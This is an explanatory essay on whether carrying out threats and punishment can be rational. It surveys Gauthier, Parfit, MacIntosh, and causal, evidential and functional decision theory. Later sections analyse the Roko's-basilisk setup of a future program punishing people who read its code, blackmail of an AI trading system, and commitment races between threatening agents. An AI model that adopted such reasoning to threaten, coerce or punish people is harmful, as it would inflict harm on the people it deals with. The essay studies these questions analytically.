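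Such a policy can't include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. Suppose the punishment for the twentieth target would destroy 10,000 units of welfare. Carrying it out would bring the total to −10,090, much worse than the −1,800 without any policy. The punisher would have no reason to carry it out, and so couldn't sincerely threaten it, even if the threat had been very unlikely to fail. Gauthier's theory thus supports ordinary punishment by people who make many threats, but not the all-out nuclear retaliation he had defended in 1984. He also suspects that fully rational people might never threaten one another, because it may be rational to adopt a policy of resisting anyone who would make threats.

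### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

Parfit finished his paper in 1994 without taking *Assure and Threaten* into account, but his objection also applies to the punishment of the twentieth target. He thinks it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. To show this, he considers threat-fulfillers, who are disposed to carry out their threats even at a loss, and threat-ignorers, who are disposed to disregard threats even when giving in would be better for them.

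In Parfit's example Your Fatal Threat, he and the reader are on a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. The reader has become a threat-fulfiller and tries to enslave Parfit by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. Parfit's only defence is to become a threat-ignorer, since it is pointless to threaten someone who ignores threats, and he succeeds in becoming one. Then, in a momentary lapse, the reader threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut.

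Gauthier's earliest view was that it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. He at first accepted that, on this view, Parfit should refuse to give up the coconut even though he would die. In the running example, the punisher should likewise punish any offender, as long as the punisher reasonably expected to benefit from becoming a threat-fulfiller.

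Gauthier later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made their life go better. Parfit's disposition is about to get him killed, so the revised view no longer requires him to act on it. But if being a threat-ignorer had saved his life some time ago, acquiring the disposition would have made his life go better on the whole, and the revised view would again require him to refuse to give up the coconut. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so giving up the coconut would mean freedom rather than slavery. He sees no reason to die merely because the disposition was once useful.

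This revised view implies much the same about the punisher as Gauthier's later account of policies. The punisher should spare an offender who was the only target, but should punish the twentieth target because the disposition deterred the other nineteen. Parfit's question is just as awkward for this view. The nineteen will remain unpunished, and their would-be victims unharmed, whatever the punisher does now. Punishing the last offender makes things worse by 45, and it is hard to see why the earlier successes should be a reason to do it.

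Gauthier could avoid the problem by holding that it is rational to act on a disposition only if having it is useful at the time. The punisher would then spare the twentieth target as well, and punish only while there were still later targets who could see the disposition. But the farmer moving to Florida would have no reason to help the neighbour either, since by then being trustworthy has already secured help with the harvest. Gauthier could therefore no longer show, as he wanted to, that it is rational to keep agreements even when one would benefit from breaking them.

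He might reply that people can't drop a disposition the moment it becomes inconvenient. Parfit thinks that if he couldn't bring himself to hand over the coconut, the strength of his disposition might spare him some kinds of criticism, but his refusal would still be irrational. The same goes for a vengeful punisher who can't bear to let the offender go.

Parfit's other main example, Schelling's Case, involves a more extreme disposition. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Even if the man gives in, the robber may kill them all to avoid getting caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has nothing to gain by staying. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them.

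Taking the drug was clearly rational. Gauthier holds that the crazy acts were rational too, because they convinced the robber that threats were useless. Parfit answers by changing the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The acts now have only bad effects, but they still result from a useful disposition, which on Gauthier's view is enough to make them rational. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. He calls this a case of rational irrationality, in which a person has good reason to make themselves act irrationally for a while.

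Parfit's examples are about self-interest, but his distinction applies equally well to a utilitarian aim. An act-utilitarian who accepts Kavka's conclusions can approve of becoming someone who carries out threats, while regarding any resulting punishment as a harm worth risking for deterrence, not as something to approve of in itself.

### Whether a useful belief is true

Punishers might find it easier to form the intention to punish if they believed that punishing was rational. This suggests another argument for Gauthier's view, namely that we would do better if we believed it. The argument originally started from the standard theory that an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. If believing Gauthier's theory would be best for us, it is rational, on the standard theory, to believe it. Gauthier concluded from this that his theory was true.

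Parfit reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan that the argument for Gauthier's theory fails whether or not the standard theory is true. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, because the two contradict each other. If the standard theory is false, the fact that it implies we should believe Gauthier's is no evidence that Gauthier's is true.

Gauthier later stopped relying on the standard theory, but Parfit thinks he still infers from the benefits of believing his view that it is true. A belief can be worth having even if there is no evidence for it. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality, and agreed that those beliefs could still be false. In Parfit's version, the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless they are called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie.

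*Assure and Threaten* contains a possible answer. Gauthier argues there that actions have no independent standard of success comparable to truth for beliefs. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational because using it best serves the agent's aim, and an act is rational because that way of deliberating supports it. If he is right, usefulness is what makes deliberation rational, so he isn't inferring truth from usefulness. This escapes Kagan's dilemma, but only by assuming what Parfit disputes, that an act can be rational because it is beneficial to be someone who would do it.

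Kagan's objection also limits what a utilitarian can gain from believing in desert. Since the belief makes threats more credible, a utilitarian might have reason to acquire it. But its usefulness as a deterrent is no evidence that anyone deserves to suffer.

### Changing the punisher's aims

MacIntosh thinks that threats can be rational, but that Gauthier tried to defend them in the wrong way. In his 2013 paper he extends Vorobej's objection to assurances. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer's most useful intention is to leave for Florida without returning the help. Gauthier changes how people deliberate but not what they desire, and their desires give them a reason to go back on the commitment as soon as it has had its effect.

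MacIntosh proposes changing the deterrer's desires as well. The deterrer starts by wanting as little harm as possible to everyone, including the enemy. Only a sincere intention to retaliate is likely to prevent an attack, so the deterrer should come to want as little harm as possible except the harm they had to threaten to make an attack less likely. Retaliating would serve this new aim, so the deterrer can rationally intend it. If the attack comes, they have no reason to return to their old aim, because that would stop them achieving the new one.

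He thinks a fully rational person's desires would adjust automatically, without a hypnotist or a drug, when the change served their existing aims, much as beliefs adjust to evidence. If he is right, a punisher in the running example can form the intention to punish and will carry it out after the offence. But if the punisher learns that no threat could have made this target less likely to offend, the new aim gives no reason to punish. An offender who was nearly deterred would therefore be punished, while one whom no threat could have influenced would go free.

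MacIntosh argues that aims must be able to change, because any theory with a fixed aim leads to contradictory advice. Suppose a hypnotist could make the punisher intend to punish. The aim of increasing welfare is a reason to visit the hypnotist, because the intention will probably prevent an offence. But the theory also forbids intending to act against that aim, and so seems to forbid the visit. Parfit would not accept the second half of this argument, because he thinks that under the standard theory it can be rational to acquire a disposition even if the resulting acts are irrational. He admits that people who can change their dispositions will then be unable to do everything that is rational under the theory, but he doesn't regard this as a contradiction.

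Lewis had considered a similar proposal in a footnote. Giving oneself an intention may involve giving oneself a desire to carry it out, so that carrying it out would fulfil a desire. Lewis called carrying it out rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire doesn't fit with the others. MacIntosh's exception for threatened harms is meant to make it fit. But the deterrer still wants to prevent harm in general, and retaliation is no less painful because it was threatened.

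This proposal comes closer to the utilitarian's problem than Gauthier's farmers do, since MacIntosh's deterrer begins by caring about everybody. MacIntosh also applies it to people who aim at whatever is objectively good. On his view, retaliation may still do pointless harm, but that no longer gives the deterrer a reason not to retaliate. An act-utilitarian can agree that becoming such a person would be useful, but will still object that the punisher follows through only because they have stopped counting the target's suffering in the usual way.

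## Decision theories that give the punisher a reason to follow through

MacIntosh gives the punisher a reason to punish by changing what the punisher wants. Several newer decision theories keep the punisher's aims the same and change what counts as depending on the punisher's choice. A utilitarian who accepts one of these theories still counts all the target's suffering as a loss, but may conclude that punishing is the better option even after the offence.

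### Newcomb's problem

These theories grew out of a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent faces a transparent box A, which contains 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box B, which contains either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Beforehand, a predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time put the million in box B if they expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

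Taking only box B yields an average of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars, while taking both boxes yields an average of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 dollars. That seems a good reason to take only box B. But the predictor has gone, and whether or not the million is there, taking both boxes brings in 1,000 dollars more than taking box B alone.

Evidential decision theory supports taking one box because it weights each outcome by its probability given the act, whether or not the act causes the outcome. Causal decision theory supports taking both boxes because it compares acts only by their effects and holds everything else fixed, including the contents of box B. The two theories agree in the umbrella example, since carrying an umbrella neither affects the rain nor tells the walker anything about it.

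Evidential decision theory also has an awkward case, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives them cancer. The theory seems to advise people who enjoy smoking to give it up, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. Causal decision theory permits them to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that recommends taking one box and also permits smoking. They think the cases differ because the predictor works out how the agent reasons, while the lesion does not.

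Causal and evidential decision theory can also disagree about punishment. Suppose a target who is good at predicting the punisher's decisions has already chosen whether to offend, and the punisher must decide whether to punish any offence before finding out if there was one. A causal punisher reasons that the target's choice is now fixed, so a decision to punish can only add a loss of 45 if the target has offended. An evidential punisher treats a decision to punish as good evidence that the target foresaw it and held back, and decides to punish if that evidence is strong enough.

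### Seeing what is in the box

Usually the punisher knows about the offence before deciding whether to punish it. In Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, box B is transparent too, and the predictor fills it if they expect the agent to take only box B on seeing both boxes full. When the agent sees the million, causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory now does too, because the choice is no longer evidence about what is in box B. For the same reason, both theories recommend that a punisher who has seen the offence spare the target.

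Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent should take only box B, even when the million is visible. People disposed to do so get about 990,000 dollars on average, while people disposed to take both get 11,000, because the predictor seldom fills the box for them. The same reasoning applies to Parfit's example of a driver who finds a traveller dying in the desert. The driver, who can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy, will take the traveller to the city only if the traveller is going to pay 1,000 dollars on arrival. A traveller who reasons causally or evidentially will see no point in paying once in the city, can't honestly promise to pay, and so dies in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, although the two problems have the same structure.

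### What each theory holds fixed

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes two ideas behind the newer theories. One is policy selection. The agent works out which policy would have been best before taking any observations into account, and then does what that policy requires, rather than choosing the best act in the situation it observes. Soares and Fallenstein see Gauthier's 1994 paper as a forerunner.

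The other idea is logical dependence. Suppose two copies of the same program play a prisoner's dilemma and can't communicate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A causal reasoner assigns some fixed probability $p$ to the other copy's cooperating, expects $2p$ from cooperating and $2p+1$ from defecting, and so defects. But the copies run the same program on the same input, so they can't choose differently. A reasoner who takes this into account compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Neither copy causes the other's choice, but both choices depend on what the program outputs, just as two calculators' answers depend on the same arithmetic.

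Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory uses logical dependence but, on the usual reading, still conditions on what the agent has seen. In 2009, the cryptographer Wei Dai combined logical dependence with policy selection in his updateless decision theory. Functional decision theory is a later statement of much the same approach. Levinstein and Soares defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), published in a philosophy journal. The table's last column shows what each theory recommends to a punisher who knows that the only target there will ever be has offended.

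| Theory | What changes when the agent imagines choosing differently | What stays fixed | Does it condition on the offence? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The act and its effects | Everything else, including the target's past choice | Yes | Spare |
| Evidential | The act and whatever it is evidence about | What the agent has observed | Yes | Spare |
| Timeless | The output of the agent's reasoning, and every accurate prediction of it | What the agent has observed | Yes, on the usual reading | Spare |
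| Updateless | The whole policy, and every accurate prediction of it | Facts that don't depend on the policy | No | Punish, if targets can read the policy well enough |
| Functional | The output of the decision function in this situation, and every accurate prediction of it | Facts that don't depend on that output | No | Punish, if targets can read the policy well enough |

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, express the main differences as formulas. Let $U$ be utility, $a$ an act, $\pi$ a policy and $o$ what the agent has observed. The notation $do(a)$ means setting the act to $a$ from outside while leaving everything it doesn't affect as it was. The theories then maximise

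$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{evidential:}\quad & E[U \mid a, o]\\
\text{causal:}\quad & E[U \mid do(a), o]\\
\text{functional:}\quad & E[U \mid do(\pi)].
\end{aligned}
$$

In the functional formula, changing the policy also changes whatever logically depends on it. The formula doesn't include the observation $o$, so it still counts the outcome in which the target held back, even after the offence. The functional theorist leaves the 1,000 dollars behind when both boxes are transparent because of this omission, not because of logical dependence. MacDermott and his colleagues also describe a version of functional decision theory that conditions on observations, and it takes one box in the original problem and both in the transparent one. If timeless decision theory works the same way, it gives the punisher no reason to punish an offence they already know about.

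### An earlier agent who has read the later agent's code

LessWrong's article on Roko's basilisk describes a case in which the threatened agent lives before the one who threatens. Call the earlier agent Alice and the later one Bob. Bob is a computer program, and Alice has its complete source code. In the article, Bob wants Alice to leave it a large sum of money. With the offence from the running example instead, the case goes like this:

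1. Alice reads the code and works out what Bob will do if it learns that she has offended.
2. She decides whether to offend.
3. Someone builds Bob, perhaps long after Alice's choice.
4. Bob learns what Alice did, runs its code and either punishes her or doesn't.

If Alice's calculation in step 1 is correct, its result matches what Bob does in step 4 because both come from the same code. Bob doesn't send a message back in time. Alice needs to know only how Bob responds to an offence, not whether she will actually be punished, which depends on a choice she hasn't made yet. MacDermott and colleagues recommend setting up all such problems this way, with predictions about the agent's decision rule rather than its final act. Otherwise an agent could follow a rule that makes every prediction about it false.

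Suppose Bob is a causal reasoner. By step 4, Alice's choice is in the past and punishing her would only waste resources, so Bob spares her. Alice can see this in Bob's code, so she offends.

A causal punisher who exists before the target chooses might avoid this problem by binding themselves to punish and letting the target see it. Bob can't do this, because it comes into existence only after Alice has decided. Soares and Fallenstein show that the difficulty is more general. A causal reasoner that could rewrite its own code would do so to influence later predictions, but would see no reason to do so for a prediction already made from the old code.

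Now suppose Bob uses functional decision theory. On learning of the offence, Bob considers what follows if its code responds to offences by punishing. In that case Alice's calculation gave the same answer and she held back, for a total of 0. If the code responds by sparing, she foresaw that and offended, for a total of −90. Bob therefore punishes. Alice works this out in step 1 and doesn't offend, so Bob never has to punish anyone. (This assumes that she gives in to the threat, which she may have good reason not to do.)

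Choosing policies may not give the punisher a reason to follow through if it ignores logical dependence. A causal reasoner that chooses policies would treat Alice's copy of the code as separate from its own, so it would expect a change in its policy to leave her copy, and therefore her choice, unchanged. MacDermott and his colleagues find that such a reasoner takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's forecast depends on the reasoner's own policy, but defects against its twin. According to LessWrong's article, both timeless and updateless reasoners can threaten Alice. This is true of a timeless reasoner only if it somehow avoids taking the known offence as given.

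In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends causal decision theory but thinks it recommends taking one box in one case. He argues that a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating a person's thoughts. If such a simulation would be conscious, a person making the choice can't tell whether they are the real chooser or the simulation, and a simulation's choosing one box causes the predictor to fill it.

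The same reasoning could give a causal Bob a reason to punish. Suppose Bob thinks there is a probability $h$ that it is a simulation Alice is running in step 1. If it is, deciding to punish will make her hold back and save 90. If it isn't, punishing will lose 45. Bob should punish if

$$90h > 45(1-h),$$

that is, if $h$ is above one third. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a recent essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, objects to this kind of reasoning that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care how much money the real person gets. This doesn't apply to a utilitarian Bob, who cares about the total whether or not it is the real Bob. But Alice would have to simulate Bob in enough detail for the simulation to be unable to tell the difference. If she merely reads the code and draws conclusions from it, a causal Bob has no such doubt and spares her.

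### How well the target must read the policy

Few targets could read a punisher's policy as reliably as Alice does. Suppose the target in the running example reads the policy correctly with probability $r$ and otherwise assumes there will be no punishment.

Under a policy of punishing, only targets who misread it offend, so the average total is $-135(1-r)$. Under a policy of sparing, every target offends and the total is −90. The policy of punishing is better if

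$$-135(1-r) > -90, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad r > \tfrac13.$$

This is the same condition the rule-utilitarian sets, that fewer than two thirds of targets offend. If a target has an even chance of reading the policy, punishing averages −67.5 and is clearly worth it. If the chance is one in five, punishing averages −108, and the punisher should adopt a policy of sparing offenders.

The threshold depends on how the harm of the punishment compares with the harm of the offence. If the offence lowers the total by $H$ and punishing it lowers the total by a further $C$, punishing is the better policy when

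$$r > \frac{C}{H+C}.$$

Suppose the punishment harmed the target by 400 instead of 40. With the punisher's loss of 5, $C$ would be 405 and the threshold would rise to about 82 per cent. The harsher punishment would deter targets who read the policy correctly no more than before, but it would do ten times as much harm to those who misread it. A utilitarian who reasons about policies therefore wants the mildest punishment that deters.

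They also have reason to punish by lottery, since a chance of just over one quarter is enough to deter a target who reads the policy. The average loss from punishing an offender then falls from 45 to about 11, and the threshold for $r$ falls from one third to about one ninth. A punisher who uses this policy will spare almost three quarters of the targets who misread it.

### When the target's belief doesn't depend on the policy

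The calculation assumes that targets are more likely to hold back if the punisher really would punish. Suppose instead that the target has a fixed opinion about the punisher, perhaps from a rumour, and holds back with probability $s$ whatever the true policy is. A sincere threat is then no more convincing than a bluff, and punishing the targets who offend anyway lowers the average total by

$$45(1-s).$$

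This is a pure loss unless $s$ is 1, in which case nobody offends and the policies are equally good. The loss remains even if the rumour is very effective. If 80 per cent of targets hold back because of it, the total averages −27 with punishment and −18 without. Even by the standards of functional decision theory, the punisher does best if people believe the threat and nobody carries it out, because a policy of punishing can't be credited with a belief that people would have held without it.

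Yudkowsky made this point about Roko's argument in a 2014 discussion quoted in LessWrong's article. He compared the punisher to a player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma who would most like to defect while the other player cooperates, expecting cooperation in return. For the punisher, defecting means letting the target believe the threat and then not using any resources to punish. To rule this out, the target must know very well how the punisher decides. Alice knows this because she has the code, but it is much less clear that anyone alive today could know it about a future machine.

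The target's certainty that the punisher will follow through is therefore no substitute for knowing it. If the target would have been just as certain about a punisher who was bluffing, that certainty gives the punisher no reason to follow through.

### MacAskill's bomb

The best-known objection to functional decision theory comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, whose *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes someone who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn them slowly to death if they take it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs 100 dollars. A long-dead predictor, who is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb there after predicting that the person would take the right box. If the predictor had expected them to take the left box, both boxes would be empty. The person is the last one alive in the universe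 and will never face another predictor.

Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend the right box, while functional decision theory recommends the left one. If the person's decision function gave the answer "left", the predictor's simulation of it would almost certainly have given the same answer, there would be no bomb, and the person would save 100 dollars. MacAskill thinks this recommendation violates the basic requirement that someone who knows for certain what each option will lead to should choose the one with the best result.

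A punisher who faces an isolated offender also knows what each option will lead to, and functional decision theory can recommend the option that is worse by 45. The bomb is a closer parallel to punishment than the transparent boxes. The agent who leaves 1,000 dollars behind has the million, and the traveller who pays the driver is alive, so both are much better off than they would have been without the disposition to act that way. The person with the bomb and the punisher have gained nothing from their dispositions, which failed on this occasion. Someone who accepts Gauthier's distinction between keeping assurances and carrying out failed threats, which functional decision theory doesn't make, could therefore accept the theory's advice about the boxes and the traveller but reject its advice to punish.

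Defenders of the theory judge the choice from an earlier point in time. Someone who settles on "left" in advance almost certainly saves 100 dollars, at a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of burning to death. Most people take a greater risk when they cross a road. This shows that the policy is good to have. MacAskill can accept that, but he denies that it gives the person a reason to burn to death once the bomb is in front of them.

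A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Bentham's Bulldog essay replied that this objection assumes causal decision theory and would equally support taking both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. That seems mistaken, because evidential decision theory also tells the person to avoid the bomb, yet it recommends taking one box in the original problem.

Another reply gives up the claim that going left is rational. *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as Commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests treating functional decision theory as a theory of what to commit to. Everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance can be useful. A person can therefore commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to do. Someone who has made this commitment and then sees the bomb goes left out of loyalty to their past self, even though going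 left is irrational at that point. The post's author doesn't think this is the best way to understand the theory, but hopes it makes the advice easier to accept.

The proposal is close to Parfit's view that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. It helps a punisher who commits before the target forms a belief about them, but it doesn't help Bob if he starts out as a causal reasoner, because Alice read the code before he could commit to anything. The post argues that people hardly ever face this problem, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter.

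### What would depend on the punisher's decision

The theory also requires agents to imagine something impossible. If the punisher's decision function outputs "punish", it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 necessarily equals 7336. To evaluate sparing the target, the punisher has to imagine the function giving a different output and work out what else would be different. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no general method for this and call it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

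Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal and criticised it in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), doubts that a method exists. In mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption, so if the function doesn't output "spare", assuming that it does would imply both that the target offends and that the target doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians often reason sensibly about conjectures that may be false. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy adds that agents don't know their own output while they are still calculating it. They can assume each possible output in turn and work out what it implies about any other copy of the program, even one in a different programming language.

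This answer works well for exact copies and translations, so it may be enough for Alice. It is less helpful when the target has only a rough idea of how the punisher thinks. The Bentham's Bulldog essay argues that there is no fact about whether a similar person's decision procedure would have given a different answer if mine had. It concludes that the theory gives no definite advice in any realistic case. In the running example, this would mean that $r$ has no definite value unless the target works from the punisher's actual code.

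MacDermott and his colleagues suggest avoiding the problem with an updateless version of evidential decision theory. It also chooses policies without conditioning on observations, but it needs only the statistical connection between policies and predictions, which people can learn by observing similar agents. The drawback is that it takes into account connections that functional decision theory is meant to ignore, such as the one between smoking and cancer in the lesion case.

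MacAskill thinks most predictions depend on statistical connections of this sort. For example, a predictor might know only the agent's nationality, and that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. The prediction doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, so functional decision theory seems to recommend taking both boxes. Most targets judge punishers in a similar way. A burglar might expect a judge to be harsh because judges in that county usually are, without modelling how this judge thinks. The burglar may be right nine times out of ten, but a judge who follows functional decision theory and is deciding about a single burglar would treat the burglar's belief as fixed, which makes punishment a pure loss again. Neal, working from causal decision theory, also argues for taking both boxes in Newcomb problems that someone could set up today, with predictions based on statistical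 patterns.

MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a predictor who models the agent and one who merely relies on a correlation, so if we make a predictor slightly more sophisticated at each step, the theory's advice must change suddenly at some point. This objection seems weaker. If dependence comes in degrees, $r$ can rise gradually, and the advice to the punisher changes at one third because the two policies are equally good there. The umbrella example has a similar threshold. But this reply requires a way to measure the degree of dependence, which defenders have not provided.

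### Which theory does better

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that people who follow their theory get more of what they want. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that authors often claim one decision theory does better than another without defining "better", and cites Levinstein and Soares as an example.

In the running example, the definition determines which punishers do better. Take 100 functional punishers and 100 causal ones, each with a single target who has a 0.9 chance of reading the policy. About 90 of the functional punishers never see an offence, and the other ten each see one and punish it, so their average total is −13.5. The causal punishers all see an offence and spare the offender, so their average is −90, which is far worse. But among punishers who face an offender, the causal ones always do better by 45. Schwarz makes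 the same point about the transparent boxes, where anyone who can already see the million gets more by taking both.

Sjölander proposes judging a decision theory by what would happen if everyone in a population had to follow it. This standard is clear, but how well punishers did by it would depend on whether their targets noticed the change. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, has the theories compete directly in a simulated population. Success in such a contest is evidence that a disposition is useful, but it doesn't answer Parfit's objection that acting on a useful disposition may still be irrational.

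Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that functional decision theory is superior to what they call fair problems, where the outcome depends on what agents do and not on which theory they use. They have not found a precise definition of fairness. In Schwarz's counterexample, someone is deciding whether to have children, and having them would make this person's life miserable. Their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the father would probably have had none, and the person would not exist. The person would rather exist, even miserably, so following the theory means having children. They end up with a much worse life than a causal reasoner in the same position.

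Schwarz concedes that he can't refute the theory from premises both sides accept. He calls some of its recommendations insane, while its supporters think his own choices would be irrational. But he thinks someone designing successful agents could get most of the theory's benefits by giving causal reasoners different preferences. Agents who care about each other will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and vengeful agents will be hard to blackmail. Vengefulness also makes a punisher's threats more credible, but concern for the offender makes them less credible.

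## Why the threatened person may refuse

Bob's policy of punishing deters Alice only if she gives in when she finds it in the code. If she would offend no matter what the code contains, and Bob can predict this, then punishing her would bring the total to −135, while sparing her would leave it at −90. A utilitarian Bob therefore does better with a policy of sparing her, and Alice gains 10 and goes unpunished. Parfit's threat-ignorer escaped slavery on the desert island in the same way, by removing the other person's only motive for making threats.

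| | Bob punishes offenders | Bob spares offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Alice offends only if Bob would spare her | Alice 0, total 0 | Alice 10, total −90 |
| Alice always offends | Alice −30, total −135 | Alice 10, total −90 |

If Bob punishes offenders and Alice gives in, neither can do better by changing policy alone. The same is true if Alice always offends and Bob spares her. Alice prefers the second outcome and Bob prefers the first, so the result depends on which of them adapts to the other.

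Refusing is good for Alice but bad for the people she harms. Decision theorists who recommend refusing usually choose examples of blackmail, where most readers side with the person who refuses.

### Mechanical blackmail

In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that, once started, sends the victim a letter and publishes the information unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program herself once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Because the program carries out the threat, she never has to decide whether to follow through.

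A victim who reasons causally or evidentially reads the letter, compares losing 1,000 dollars with losing 1,000,000, and pays. The blackmailer sends the letter because she can foresee this. Such victims would have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse. A victim who follows functional decision theory compares policies instead, and refuses, because a blackmailer who predicts perfectly sends the letter only to people who would pay.

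Refusing can still be the better policy if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.0009 chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Someone who would pay always receives the letter and always loses 1,000 dollars. Someone who would refuse loses on average

$$0.0009 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 900 \text{ dollars},$$

so refusing is better by 100 dollars. The two policies are equally good when the chance of error is 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the victim should pay if it is 0.011 per cent, but this must be a slip for 0.11 per cent, since 0.011 per cent would mean an average loss of only 110 dollars.

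More generally, if people who would pay are always blackmailed, refusing is better when

$$\text{chance of error} < \frac{\text{sum demanded}}{\text{damage threatened}}.$$

A small demand backed by a huge threat is the hardest to refuse. If the blackmailer asked for just 10 dollars, refusing would be the better policy only if she made fewer than one mistake in 100,000.

Under the theory, a victim should refuse to pay even after receiving the letter, knowing that the blackmailer has made one of her rare mistakes and that refusing will lose 999,000 dollars more than paying. MacAskill's objection about the bomb also applies to this case.

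### Retro-blackmail

A causal reasoner that sees blackmail coming can try to prevent it by binding itself to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which it sees no reason to bind itself. A wealthy AI system trades on the stock market, and a researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the system and the researcher at least $150 million each. The virus stays inactive for a day after release, and only a payment of $100 million from the system can stop it. The researcher is honest and risk-averse, and releases the virus only when confident that the system will pay.

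If the researcher hasn't yet obtained the system's code, a causal reasoner will rewrite itself so that it can't pay, because the researcher will read the new code and leave it alone. In retro-blackmail, the researcher already has the original code. The system can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and has to predict whether it will.

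The causal reasoner treats that prediction as independent of what it does now. If the researcher predicts that it will bind itself, no virus is coming and the change is unnecessary. If the researcher predicts that it won't, the virus is coming anyway, and a system that can't pay will lose 150 million dollars instead of 100 million. On this reasoning, the change can only do harm. A system that was sure the virus was coming would pay 49 million dollars to avoid the change. The researcher can work this out from the original code, so the researcher releases the virus.

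A system that recognises logical dependence expects the researcher's model of it to reach the same conclusion it does. If it commits to refusing, the researcher will have predicted that and won't send the virus. Choosing policies isn't enough without recognising this dependence. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal reasoner that chooses policies refuses to pay in the ordinary version but still pays in retro-blackmail. Bob, when reasoning causally about punishment, had the same problem, because Alice had read the code before Bob could commit to anything.

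Refusing is much safer here than in mechanical blackmail, because the payment demanded is only two thirds of the damage. If the researcher always uses the virus against systems that would pay, refusing is better unless the researcher also mistakenly attacks more than two thirds of those that would refuse.

### When refusing fails

Refusing protects the target only if it makes punishment less likely. In the running example, let $u$ be the chance that the punisher punishes a target who is known to refuse. Offending is then worth $10-40u$ to the target, so the target gains by refusing only if $u$ is below one quarter.

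For an ordinary thief, $u$ may be well above that. Judges don't release thieves on the grounds that prison could never have deterred them. The state usually can't tell which thieves those are, and it applies one policy to everyone. A utilitarian punisher who can't tell refusers from other targets has reason to keep punishing as long as fewer than two thirds of all targets offend. If there were enough refusers, they could defeat the policy together, but a lone refuser would still be punished.

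Refusing also fails against someone who wants to punish. A vengeful punisher, or one who believes that offenders deserve to suffer, is giving what Schelling would call a warning, because their reason for punishing doesn't depend on the target's policy. Changing that policy therefore won't remove the reason.

Finally, the punisher may already have committed to punishing. If Alice reads the code and finds that Bob will punish her for offending, however she reasons, then always offending gets her −30 and giving in gets her 0. She may regret that she wasn't known for refusing threats before anyone wrote the code, but she can't change what Bob will do now.

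The target's refusal has to be credible too, because anyone can claim never to give in to threats, including people who would give in at once.

### The race to commit

If the side that commits first can make the other adapt, both have reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) describes this as a danger for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether somebody's earlier bad behaviour produced their present options. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver wins by being the first to throw their steering wheel out of the window, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

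In ordinary Chicken, we can see who threw out their steering wheel first. When the two sides only predict each other, the order is harder to determine. Alice living long before Bob doesn't settle it. If she reads the code and adapts to it, Bob's policy came first in the sense that matters. If she resolves to offend before opening the code, and Bob's designers or Bob's own reasoning take account of people like her, her policy came first. Kokotajlo explains that each agent learns about the other and makes commitments on its own timeline, and gives way to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses. "First" here therefore doesn't refer to clock time, and there is no shared clock for comparing the two timelines.

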